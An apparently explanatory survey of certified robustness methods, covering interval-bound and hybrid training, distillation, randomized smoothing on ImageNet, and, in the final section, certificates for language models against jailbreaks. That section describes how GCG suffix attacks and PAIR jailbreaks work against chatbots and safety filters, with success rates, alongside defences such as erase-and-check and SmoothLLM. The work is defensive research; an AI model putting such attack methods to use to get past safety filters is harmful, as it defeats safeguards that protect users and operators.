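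### Mixing attacks and bounds

Better verifiers, using branch-and-bound, could prove robustness where interval bounds fail. A network therefore no longer had to satisfy the interval bounds completely, and researchers began to train with a mixture of attacks and bounds.

TAPS, a method from 2023, splits the network into two parts. It uses interval bounds to compute a box containing every output the first part can produce from the perturbed inputs, then runs a PGD attack within that box to search for values that make the second part fail. The method can overestimate the worst-case loss because the box is too large, and underestimate it because the attack may miss the worst point in the box. These errors partly offset each other.

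SABR, another hybrid, runs an attack first and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the attacked image. STAPS combines this smaller box with TAPS. MTL-IBP is simpler still and takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · (loss under PGD) + α · (loss from IBP)

For the two-unit network, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.65, just above the true worst case of 0.64. Lowering α weakens the regularization. Melis and colleagues varied α in their own hybrid and found that certified accuracy rose at first as α fell, because the network became more accurate overall. Below a certain value of α, certified accuracy dropped sharply because the verifier could no longer prove much.

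These losses are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds, so a low training loss does not prove that the classifier is robust. The certificate comes entirely from the verifier that researchers run after training.

For several years it was hard to tell how much the hybrids gained, because each group tested its method with its own training schedule and verifier. *CTBench*, a library and benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2025, compared the methods under the same conditions and tuned each one carefully. Almost all of them beat their published results, and much of the newer methods' apparent advantage disappeared.

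On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the hybrid methods have almost the same certified accuracy as plain IBP. Melis and colleagues reproduce figures of 35.28% for IBP, 35.34% for SABR, 35.25% for TAPS or STAPS, and 35.41% for MTL-IBP. The hybrids improved clean accuracy, from 48.5% for IBP to 54.3% for MTL-IBP. At the smaller radius of 2/255, they also raised certified accuracy, from 56.0% to 64.4%. Avoiding excess regularization evidently helps more when the boxes are small.

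### Certified students of adversarially trained teachers

Two methods from 2026 use adversarial training to improve training for provable bounds. Both rely on distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer design as the student. It is more accurate than any certified network of that size, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about its robustness.

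In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained the student to copy the teacher's internal features, the values just before the final layer, while also training it on a hybrid loss similar to MTL-IBP. Over six runs at 8/255, this method, CC-Dist, raised mean clean accuracy from 54.1% to 55.2%. Certified accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

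Melis and colleagues used the teacher's output probabilities in their method, AD-CERT. The student sees an attacked image and has to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the original. This replaces the attack half of a hybrid loss, and IBP supplies the other half:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α · (loss from IBP)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A teacher might give "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 20%. To match these, the student must score "cat" higher than "dog" by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so the student never reaches a target. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

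Training the student on attacked images matters. When Melis and colleagues had a student copy a robust teacher on unattacked images only, with no certified training, the student's clean accuracy was slightly higher than the teacher's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.5%, compared with 42.5% for the teacher.

AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 35.84%, the highest of any ReLU network in the comparison. Its lead is too small to mean much, because a second comparison in the same paper gives AD-CERT 35.60%, and De Palma's six runs have a margin of error of half a percentage point.

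### Results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The table lists the original results from 2017 and 2018 first, then recent results. The recent attack figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, and a dash means the comparison gives no figure.

| Training | Year of result | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, wide residual network | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD, 20 steps) | – |
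| IBP | 2018 | 49.5% | 34.8% (PGD, 200 steps) | 32.0% |
| PGD, seven-layer teacher of CC-Dist | 2026 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% (first 500 images) |
| IBP, retuned | 2025 | 48.5% | – | 35.3% |
| TAPS or STAPS, retuned | 2025 | 50.0% | – | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 2025 | 54.3% | – | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 2026 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, special architecture | 2022 | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |

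The AD-CERT student's true robust accuracy is between 35.8% and 36.7%. The CC-Dist teacher's is much less certain. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 41.6% on the full test set, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 test images, even with up to ten minutes for each. The teacher may well be more robust than any of the students, but nobody can prove it. A buyer who chooses the AD-CERT student over the teacher gives up some accuracy but knows almost exactly how robust the network is.

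Comparing the methods on seven-layer networks is fair, but it doesn't show how far apart the best empirical and certified defences are. The top models on RobustBench resist AutoAttack on over 70% of test images, while the highest certified accuracy in the table is 40.4%. De Palma and colleagues argue that this gap has severely limited the use of certified defences.

SortNet gets its certificates from its architecture, which is 1-Lipschitz: no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the top class's score exceeds every other score by more than twice the radius, no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction, because the top score can fall by at most the radius and any other can rise by at most the radius. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

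### From CIFAR-10 to larger problems

TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Researchers usually test certified training on it at a radius of 1/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by only one level. The 2023 TAPS paper reported a certified accuracy of 22%, which rose to 22.3% with retuning. MTL-IBP has since reached 27.7%, and AD-CERT has reached 28.2% with a clean accuracy of 40.1%.

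Most of the improvement came from the simple weighted average. Distillation added at most half a point to certified accuracy in that comparison, though it helped clean accuracy more. De Palma ran both versions of his method six times and found a gain of 1.2 points in certified accuracy and 2.6 in clean accuracy.

The gap between certified and adversarial training is smaller here than on CIFAR-10. The AD-CERT student's teacher had an accuracy of 46.8% on clean images and 33.2% under AutoAttack, the latter only two points above the student's. Some of these teachers were also easier to verify. De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for his teacher. Melis and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of about zero for their own teacher, but they tested only ten images.

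On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, researchers shrink the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels to make certified training feasible. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of images at 1/255, with a clean accuracy of 16.0%, and called their model the first provably robust one for this dataset. They also trained a network against PGD, and it had a clean accuracy of 48.5% and an accuracy of 30.0% under attack. In 2026, CC-Dist reached a certified accuracy of 14.1%, with a clean accuracy of 28.6%. Certified accuracy has more than doubled in eight years, but it is still about half of what the 2018 PGD-trained network achieved under attack.

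### Whether certificates must cost accuracy

*Certified defences hurt generalisation* makes the most direct case against certified training. It reports that, on realistic vision tasks, certified defences do worse than empirical ones in accuracy, robustness and fairness (how evenly a model's errors fall across groups). Certified training can reduce robustness, even though robustness is its purpose, because a network has to classify an image correctly before it can do so robustly. A network that gets only half of its images right can be robust on at most half of them.

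The paper offers two hypotheses about the cause. One is the number of loose constraints these methods impose. The other is that the attacker's changes often point in the same direction as the "signal", the differences that separate one class from another. A network that must ignore every change in that direction, including exaggerated ones, loses information it needs.

The evidence on robustness is less one-sided than the evidence on accuracy. In Gowal's experiments, IBP training gave 34.8% accuracy under PGD attack, while PGD training with the same choice of networks gave 24.1%. That advantage depended on network size. Under a 20-step attack, the IBP network reached 39.9%, below the 45.8% Mądry and colleagues had reported for their wider network. De Palma and colleagues also found that pure IBP beat ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at large radii, for shallow networks with long training.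 On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, the AD-CERT student slightly outperformed its teacher under AutoAttack. For deeper networks at 8/255, though, adversarial training is clearly ahead.

Mangal and colleagues argue that there is no trade-off in theory between accuracy, robustness and efficient certification, provided that images of different classes are far enough apart. For example, a classifier could give each image the label of the nearest known example. If any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a known example that an attacker moves by at most ε is still within ε of its original position and more than ε from every example of another class. Its label therefore stays the same, and the distances serve as the certificate. The two similar traffic signs that Risse and colleagues found, 0.07 apart, would just meet the condition at ε = 8/255, where 2ε is about 0.063.

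This argument shows that a suitable function exists, but not how to learn it from 50,000 photographs. The nearest-example classifier would do badly on new pictures, because two photographs of cats can differ in almost every pixel. So Mangal's claim is compatible with a large loss of accuracy in practice, and the experiments suggest that the methods cause part of that loss. Hybrids and distillation recovered about six points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without reducing certified accuracy, which would be impossible if the earlier networks had already been at a fundamental limit.

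Certified accuracy has barely moved. The best ReLU network of 2026 is about half a point ahead of the retuned 2018 method. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius, because SortNet does so much better. Mangal and colleagues likewise consider training methods based on Lipschitz bounds the most promising. On TinyImageNet, however, SortNet certifies 18.2% of the images, the lowest figure in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. That figure comes from SortNet's designers, though, and the ReLU methods benefited from later tuning.

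## Randomized smoothing on ImageNet: guarantees by statistical sampling

Interval bounds and branch-and-bound follow an input through every layer of a network, so they become slower or looser as networks grow. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer and calculates a certificate from the size of the majority. Because it uses only the network's outputs, it was the first certification method to work for large networks on full-size ImageNet photographs, which have 224 × 224 pixels, compared with the 64 × 64 that researchers use for certified training.

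Lecuyer and colleagues built PixelDP, the first such classifier for ImageNet. They derived its guarantee from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its current name and proved the largest radius it can guarantee. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49%, compared with 16% for PixelDP.

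### A majority over noisy copies

The method can start from any classifier f. It adds random noise to every colour value of the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and runs f on the result. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Suppose f gives the top class with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer for every image closer to x, in ℓ2 distance, than

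R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The theorem holds for any f, but the certificate applies only to g. An attacker can still fool f itself as easily as before, so a system that relies on smoothing has to give its users the majority answer.

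### Why a small change cannot overturn the majority

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around x. With p = 0.99, f classifies 99% of the cloud as A and, at worst, the remaining 1% as B. When an attacker changes the image, the whole cloud shifts by the same amount. To change the majority class, the attacker needs at least half of the shifted cloud to land where f outputs B.

The worst f is the one that makes this easiest. It can answer B on only 1% of the original cloud, so it answers B where the shifted cloud is densest compared with the original. For two identical bell-shaped clouds, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift, and it rises steadily with that distance. The worst f therefore answers B everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.

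Only 1% of the original cloud lies beyond the boundary, so the boundary is 2.33σ away from x. To get half of the shifted cloud beyond it, the attacker has to move the image the full 2.33σ to the boundary. With any other f, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

A linear classifier has this kind of boundary, so the formula should give its true radius. The small classifier with weights (2, −1) had an ℓ2 radius of 0.89 at the input (1, 0). With σ = 0.5, it classifies 96.3% of the noisy copies as A, and 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.963) is also 0.89. Other classifiers may have a larger radius than the formula gives, but nobody can prove it from p alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change longer than R, some f with the same p has a majority answer that flips.

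### 100,000 runs for one certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate from this count a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and return the class with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

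Even if every copy gets the same answer, the bound stays below 1. The chance of n identical answers is pⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance equals 0.1%. For 100,000 copies that is about 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. The ceiling rises slowly with the number of copies:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
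|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

An ordinary classifier runs once per image, but certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 images in the usual test set would take over 1,500 hours of graphics-card time, according to *RRISE* (2026). Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually test smoothing on 1% of those images to save time.

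Answering a user takes much less computation than certifying the answer. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues got a prediction in 0.15 seconds and an accuracy of 65%. Their prediction procedure abstains unless one class is clearly ahead, which keeps the chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier g's true answer to at most 0.1%. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. A company could therefore certify a sample of test images before release and then use 100 copies for each user's image. The user would get the smoothed classifier's answer without a certificate for that image. An attacker could still make the procedure keep abstaining, even inside the certified radius, by pushing the leading class's share of the noisy copies close to one half.

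Small certificates also need far fewer than 100,000 runs. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires a lower bound of 0.977, and about 300 identical answers are enough for that. The runs are independent, so a user can spread them over any number of processors, as Cullen and colleagues point out. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

*LipNeXt* (2026) also objects that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. The paper presents a deterministic alternative for billion-parameter networks, so smoothing is no longer the only certificate for large models. But lowering the error rate shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 identical answers and σ = 0.5, going from one error in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it. Deterministic verifiers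 can also err in practice, as the rounding attacks of Szász and colleagues showed.

### From 49% to above 70%

A certificate is useful only if the network can recognise heavily noised images. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of 97, about 200 times the radius of 0.5 that researchers usually report. Ordinary training does not include such images. A standard ImageNet network, smoothed without any other change, had a certified accuracy of only 4% at a radius of 0.5, according to *Denoised Smoothing* (2020).

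Cohen and colleagues reached 49% by adding noise to the training images. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% with SmoothAdv, which improved the certificates by applying adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. MACER, which trains directly for a large certified radius, reached 57%.

*Denoised Smoothing* describes a way to certify an existing classifier without changing it. A separate network, the denoiser, removes most of the noise from an image before the classifier processes it. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 31% with only query access to the classifier, and to 33% with full access.

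*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. It combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million, without retraining either. Certified accuracy rose to 71.1%. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, about six points below the classifier's 88.6% without smoothing. By comparison, certified training on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of only 28.6% even in 2026.

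Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used one large step. The full process produces sharper pictures, but it adds details that were not in the original and may belong to a different class. A single step gives a blurry picture that is usually closer to the original. In experiments on CIFAR-10, they also found that training a denoiser on many noise levels helps. At σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate on images from a denoiser trained only on that level, and 72.3% accurate on images from one trained on the full range.

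Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) reported a higher figure, 74%, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They used a procedure like PGD to search for noise that the diffusion model removes badly, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. But they certified only 100 photographs, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Carlini's 71.1% comes from 1,000 photographs. The new method may therefore be no better at this radius, though its lead is larger at bigger radii.

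| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 2019 | 33% | 16% | – | – | – |
| Training on noisy images | 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| MACER | 2020 | 68% | 57% | 43% | 25% | 14% |
| Custom denoiser | 2020 | 60% | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| DRT, for groups of networks | 2021 | 52% | 47% | 44% | 30% | 23% |
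| Diffusion denoiser | 2022 | 83% | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on badly removed noise | 2025 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The clean accuracies are those of the classifiers in the 0.5 column. Carlini's classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 1.0, which is above the sampling ceiling for that noise level. The classifier with σ = 1.0 certifies 29.5% at radius 2.0, but its clean accuracy falls to 60%.

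*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses this problem by choosing the noise level separately for each image. Because an attacker might try to change the chosen level, the method also certifies that choice, using a second smoothed network. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities add. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the method needs about 60% more computation per answer than standard smoothing.

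### What a radius of 0.5 covers

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one colour value by 127 brightness levels, 100 values by almost 13 levels each, or 1,000 values by 4. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can move by only

0.5 / √150,528 × 255 ≈ 0.33 levels

Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the image would erase a change of a third of a level. Shifting every value by one level produces a change of length 1.52, three times the certified radius, yet a person would not notice it.

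Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. A certificate for an ℓp ball of radius r in d dimensions also covers an ℓq ball, but if q is larger than p, the radius of that ball is only

r · d^(1/q − 1/p)

Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, which is 388 for these photographs, converts it to an ℓ∞ radius. Covering the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would therefore require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, but the largest radius in the results above is 3.0.

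For very small changes, smoothing still compares well with certified training after the conversion. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by up to 2.3 levels at once. Carlini's best CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified accuracy of 65.5% at that radius, and therefore at least 65.5% at the ℓ∞ radius 2/255, where the hybrid method MTL-IBP reached 64.4%. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because Carlini's models are much larger and used extra training images. Without those images, the certified accuracy is 63.8%.

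Smoothing falls behind certified training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to cover that radius on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the same kind of smoothed classifier has only 35.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. Certified training achieves about the same accuracy at the full 8/255.

### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but changing the noise doesn't help much against ℓ∞ attacks on large images.

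If an attacker brightens every value in an image by ε, the sum of its d values rises by d · ε. If the noise on each value is independent and has standard deviation s, the noise in the sum is only about s · √d, because positive and negative noise mostly cancel. A classifier that uses only total brightness can therefore detect the attacker's change, and might alter its answer, unless s is at least roughly ε · √d. Smoothing's certificate uses no information about the internals of the network being smoothed, so it has to hold for such a classifier too.

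For ε = 8/255 and 150,528 values, s would have to be about 12 on a scale where white is 1. No picture would be recognisable under that much noise. Noise that brightens or darkens all the values together would hide this particular attack, but the attacker could then brighten half of the values and darken the others.

Higher resolution does not always shrink the guaranteed change per pixel, because larger versions of an image stay recognisable under heavier noise, as Cohen and colleagues observed. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. The designer can then use four times as much noise, which makes the radius four times as large and offsets the larger √d. The guaranteed change per pixel stays about as small as before.

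This barrier does not apply to interval bounds, because they use the network's weights and can rule out a classifier whose output depends only on total brightness. Smoothing ignores the weights, which lets it handle networks of any size but also prevents it from giving useful guarantees against larger ℓ∞ changes.

### Cheaper certificates

Diffusion denoisers improved accuracy but made each run slower. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 25.6 minutes per ImageNet photograph for Carlini's method and 3.0 minutes for plain smoothing. The paper's method is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods but certifies fewer images.

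Other researchers try to avoid most of the sampling. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once and approximate it near the image with a linear function. They then calculate how noise would affect the approximation and draw samples from the result without running the network again. They report certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They offer a theoretical justification for their certificates, but their samples come from the approximation rather than the network itself, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the table.

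*RRISE* describes a second network that learns to predict the outcome of the vote. The researchers then use a set of test images to correct its predictions, a technique called conformal calibration. In its usual form, the technique's guarantee holds on average over inputs similar to the test images. An attacker can choose unusual inputs, so such a guarantee would be weaker than Cohen's, whose error rate applies to each input separately.

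### Uses outside image benchmarks

*Denoised Smoothing* also applied its method to the commercial image-recognition services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai. The method needs only the services' answers, so a customer can add smoothing without the provider's help. But this was a research experiment, not a feature the companies offered. A customer who pays per request would also pay for every noisy copy.

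*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports attacks on a smoothed detector of malicious network traffic. The detector resisted the attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. However, the attacks had an ℓ∞ limit, while the certificates were for ℓ2 balls with the same numerical radius. The paper acknowledges that the certificates do not cover all the attacks that the ℓ∞ limit allows.

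None of these works names a product or operational system that uses randomized smoothing. Cullen and colleagues consider the method easier to add to existing models than interval bounds, but they wrote in 2025 that certification projects had "remained at low levels of technology readiness". They recommend that researchers develop shared, openly audited code, as the OpenDP project has done for differential privacy.

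## Certificates for language models and the attacks they leave out

Randomized smoothing adds a little noise to every colour value of an image, but text has no values that can shift slightly. A language model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers who certify language models therefore usually define the perturbation set as every prompt that an attacker can make from the original by adding or changing at most r tokens. If the attacker can only change tokens, this set is an ℓ0 ball.

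Earlier certificates for text classifiers often covered only small changes, such as swapping a word for a listed synonym, on the assumption that an attacker wants the altered text to look normal. Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need the text to look normal. GCG, the best-known automated attack, searches for a string of tokens to append to a forbidden request, and the string can be gibberish and longer than the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites success rates of up to 84% for suffixes of only 20 tokens, even against models whose weights the attacker could not see.

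### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues responded with a procedure called erase-and-check. It puts a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe, in front of the chatbot. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

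If an attacker appends six tokens to a harmful request, the version with those six tokens erased is the original request. A filter that recognises the original as harmful will trigger a rejection, whatever the six tokens are.

The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on undisguised harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured it on AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 such requests. Llama 2, a general language model that they prompted to act as a filter, recognised 92% of them. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised all 120 that they had held back for testing. When they used a version of GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter without the erasing step, 12 extra tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate from 100% to zero.

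The certificate also inherits the filter's mistakes. The 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses need no disguise, and erase-and-check promises nothing about them.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of n tokens, a suffix takes d + 1 runs of the filter and a single block inserted anywhere takes up to about n × d. If the added tokens can be scattered, the procedure has to try every way of erasing up to d of them, and the number of runs grows roughly as nᵈ. The harmful requests in the test average 16 tokens, so one with a 20-token suffix has 36:

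| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Filter runs for a 36-token prompt | Filter runs for a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 | 19,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion | more than 10⁴¹ |

On test prompts averaging about 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds to cover an inserted block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

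Every extra version is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. Erasing the last word of "How do people build a bomb shelter" leaves a question that a filter ought to reject. To reduce this problem, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts, and it then accepted about 98% of the safe prompts in the test. ChatGPT wrote those test prompts, which were short questions about topics such as supply and demand or Halloween traditions. Questions from a chemist or a security engineer would probably be harder for the filter to classify correctly.

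Erase-and-check can reject a prompt when only one version of it is flagged as harmful, because its guarantee covers only harmful prompts disguised as safe ones. People have little reason to disguise a safe prompt as a harmful one. If the procedure instead took a majority vote over the same shortened prompts, erasing up to 20 tokens could certify against suffixes of at most 10 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues also offered faster variants without a certificate, since many practical applications may not need one. One of them, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught over 90% of GCG attacks in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

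### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied random noise to the prompts of the chatbot itself. They had noticed that randomly replacing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix reduced its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge program classifies each answer as jailbroken or not, and the user receives an answer that matches the majority verdict.

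Voting amplifies the noise's effect on a single copy, whether good or bad. A vote over ten altered copies gives a safe result 99.4% of the time if 80% of such copies lead to a safe answer, but only 3% of the time if 20% do.

To calculate that share, Robey and colleagues make what they call a simplifying assumption, that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. Cohen's theorem for images needs no such assumption about the attack. It holds for every change within the radius, however the attacker found it. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only k-unstable suffixes, and an attacker can look for suffixes that survive more changes. Robey and colleagues tried this by optimizing suffixes against a simplified version of SmoothLLM that has usable gradients, and the resulting attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones.

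In tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes the jailbreak in ordinary language, which usually still makes sense with a few wrong letters. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

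SmoothLLM multiplies the computation needed for an answer by the number of copies, typically up to 20, although two copies reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 14%. The noise also makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak avoided such a loss on another benchmark.

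### Keeping 10 tokens out of 100

A certificate can hold without assumptions about the attack if the detector receives only a random part of each prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. The system draws 10 at random, hides the rest and uses a detector to classify the request as harmful or harmless. It repeats this many times and takes the majority answer.

An attacker who changes r tokens cannot affect the samples that happen to miss all of them, because those samples are the same as before the attack. The chance of such a sample is

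ρ = C(100 − r, 10) / C(100, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For five changes it is 58%, and for 20 it is 9.5%.

In the worst case, every sample that contains a changed token leads to the wrong answer. If a share p of the samples led to "harmful" before the attack, at least p − (1 − ρ) still do afterwards. For the majority to hold, this must exceed one half, so p must exceed 1.5 − ρ:

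| Changed tokens | Chance that a sample misses them all | Share p needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 58% | 92% |
| 6 | 52% | 98% |
| 7 | 47% | impossible |
| 20 | 9.5% | impossible |

Even a detector that is right on every sample from the original prompt (p = 100%) gets no certificate beyond six changes. Such a detector could still answer "safe" whenever it sees a changed token. With seven changes, 53% of the samples contain at least one changed token, so the majority vote would flip to "safe". A better proof would not raise the limit, because votes on the original prompt cannot rule out this behavior.

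The designer can extend the certificate by lowering the threshold. If the system rejected a prompt whenever 5% of the samples looked harmful, a perfect detector would be certified for 20 changes, because the attacker cannot change 9.5% of the votes. But the system would also reject a harmless prompt if 5% of its ten-token fragments looked harmful. Erase-and-check uses the lowest possible threshold, rejecting a prompt if even one version looks harmful.

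### Radii reported in 2025 and 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, used this kind of sampling with Llama-3-8B and called it Certified Semantic Smoothing. They never hide the system prompt or the formatting around a message, and they train the model to recognise harmful requests from incomplete text. With 70% of the user's tokens visible, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, an empirical result about the attacks they ran. They also report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens, based on 100,000 samples. All the certification runs together took about 450 GPU-hours on high-end cards.

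The certified radius does not follow from their proof. The proof requires the vote shares of the two answers to differ by more than 2(1 − ρ), the same condition as in the example above, but the theorem and the algorithm require only 1 − 2ρ. When the model sees 70% of the tokens, a sample misses a single changed token 30% of the time, so the shares would have to differ by more than 1.4. They cannot differ by more than 1, so the proof does not certify even one changed token. Even the weaker condition allows a radius of at most 7, not 14.6, with 100,000 samples at their stated confidence.

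A certificate of this kind is valid only if the model sees less than half of the prompt, which makes the model much less useful. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The model scored 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens and 34.2% when it saw 10%.

In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) bounded robustness from above and below. For the upper bound, they improved the GCG attack so that the text splits into the same tokens during the search as when the model later reads it. They gave the attack full access to the models and ran it against four defences that involve no randomness, including a filter that rejects gibberish. Across three open models, robustness was 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and defence and 2% in the other. Chen and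 colleagues add that such defences are still the most practical available, because real attackers know much less about the systems they face.

Under the same attack, SmoothLLM was between 62% and 68% robust, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues consider these figures far too high, because randomness disrupts the attacker's search even where a successful suffix exists. They therefore also calculated a lower bound for random defences by finding the worst detector consistent with the observed votes on the original prompt. This is a version of the knapsack problem in which each noisy version of the prompt is an item. An item's weight is the chance that noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the chance that noise produces it from the attacked prompt. The worst detector labels as harmful a set of items whose total weight equals the observed share of "harmful" votes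 and whose total value is as low as possible. That total value is the guaranteed share of "harmful" votes after an attack.

If a defence hides each token with a probability of 10%, it hides one changed token in 10% of the versions and both of two changed tokens in 1%. Even if the detector labels every version of the original prompt harmful, the system can guarantee detection after two changes only if it raises the alarm when as few as 1% of the versions are labelled harmful. Chen and colleagues prompted their detector to be very cautious about calling anything harmful, so it produced no false alarms on several sets of normal requests.

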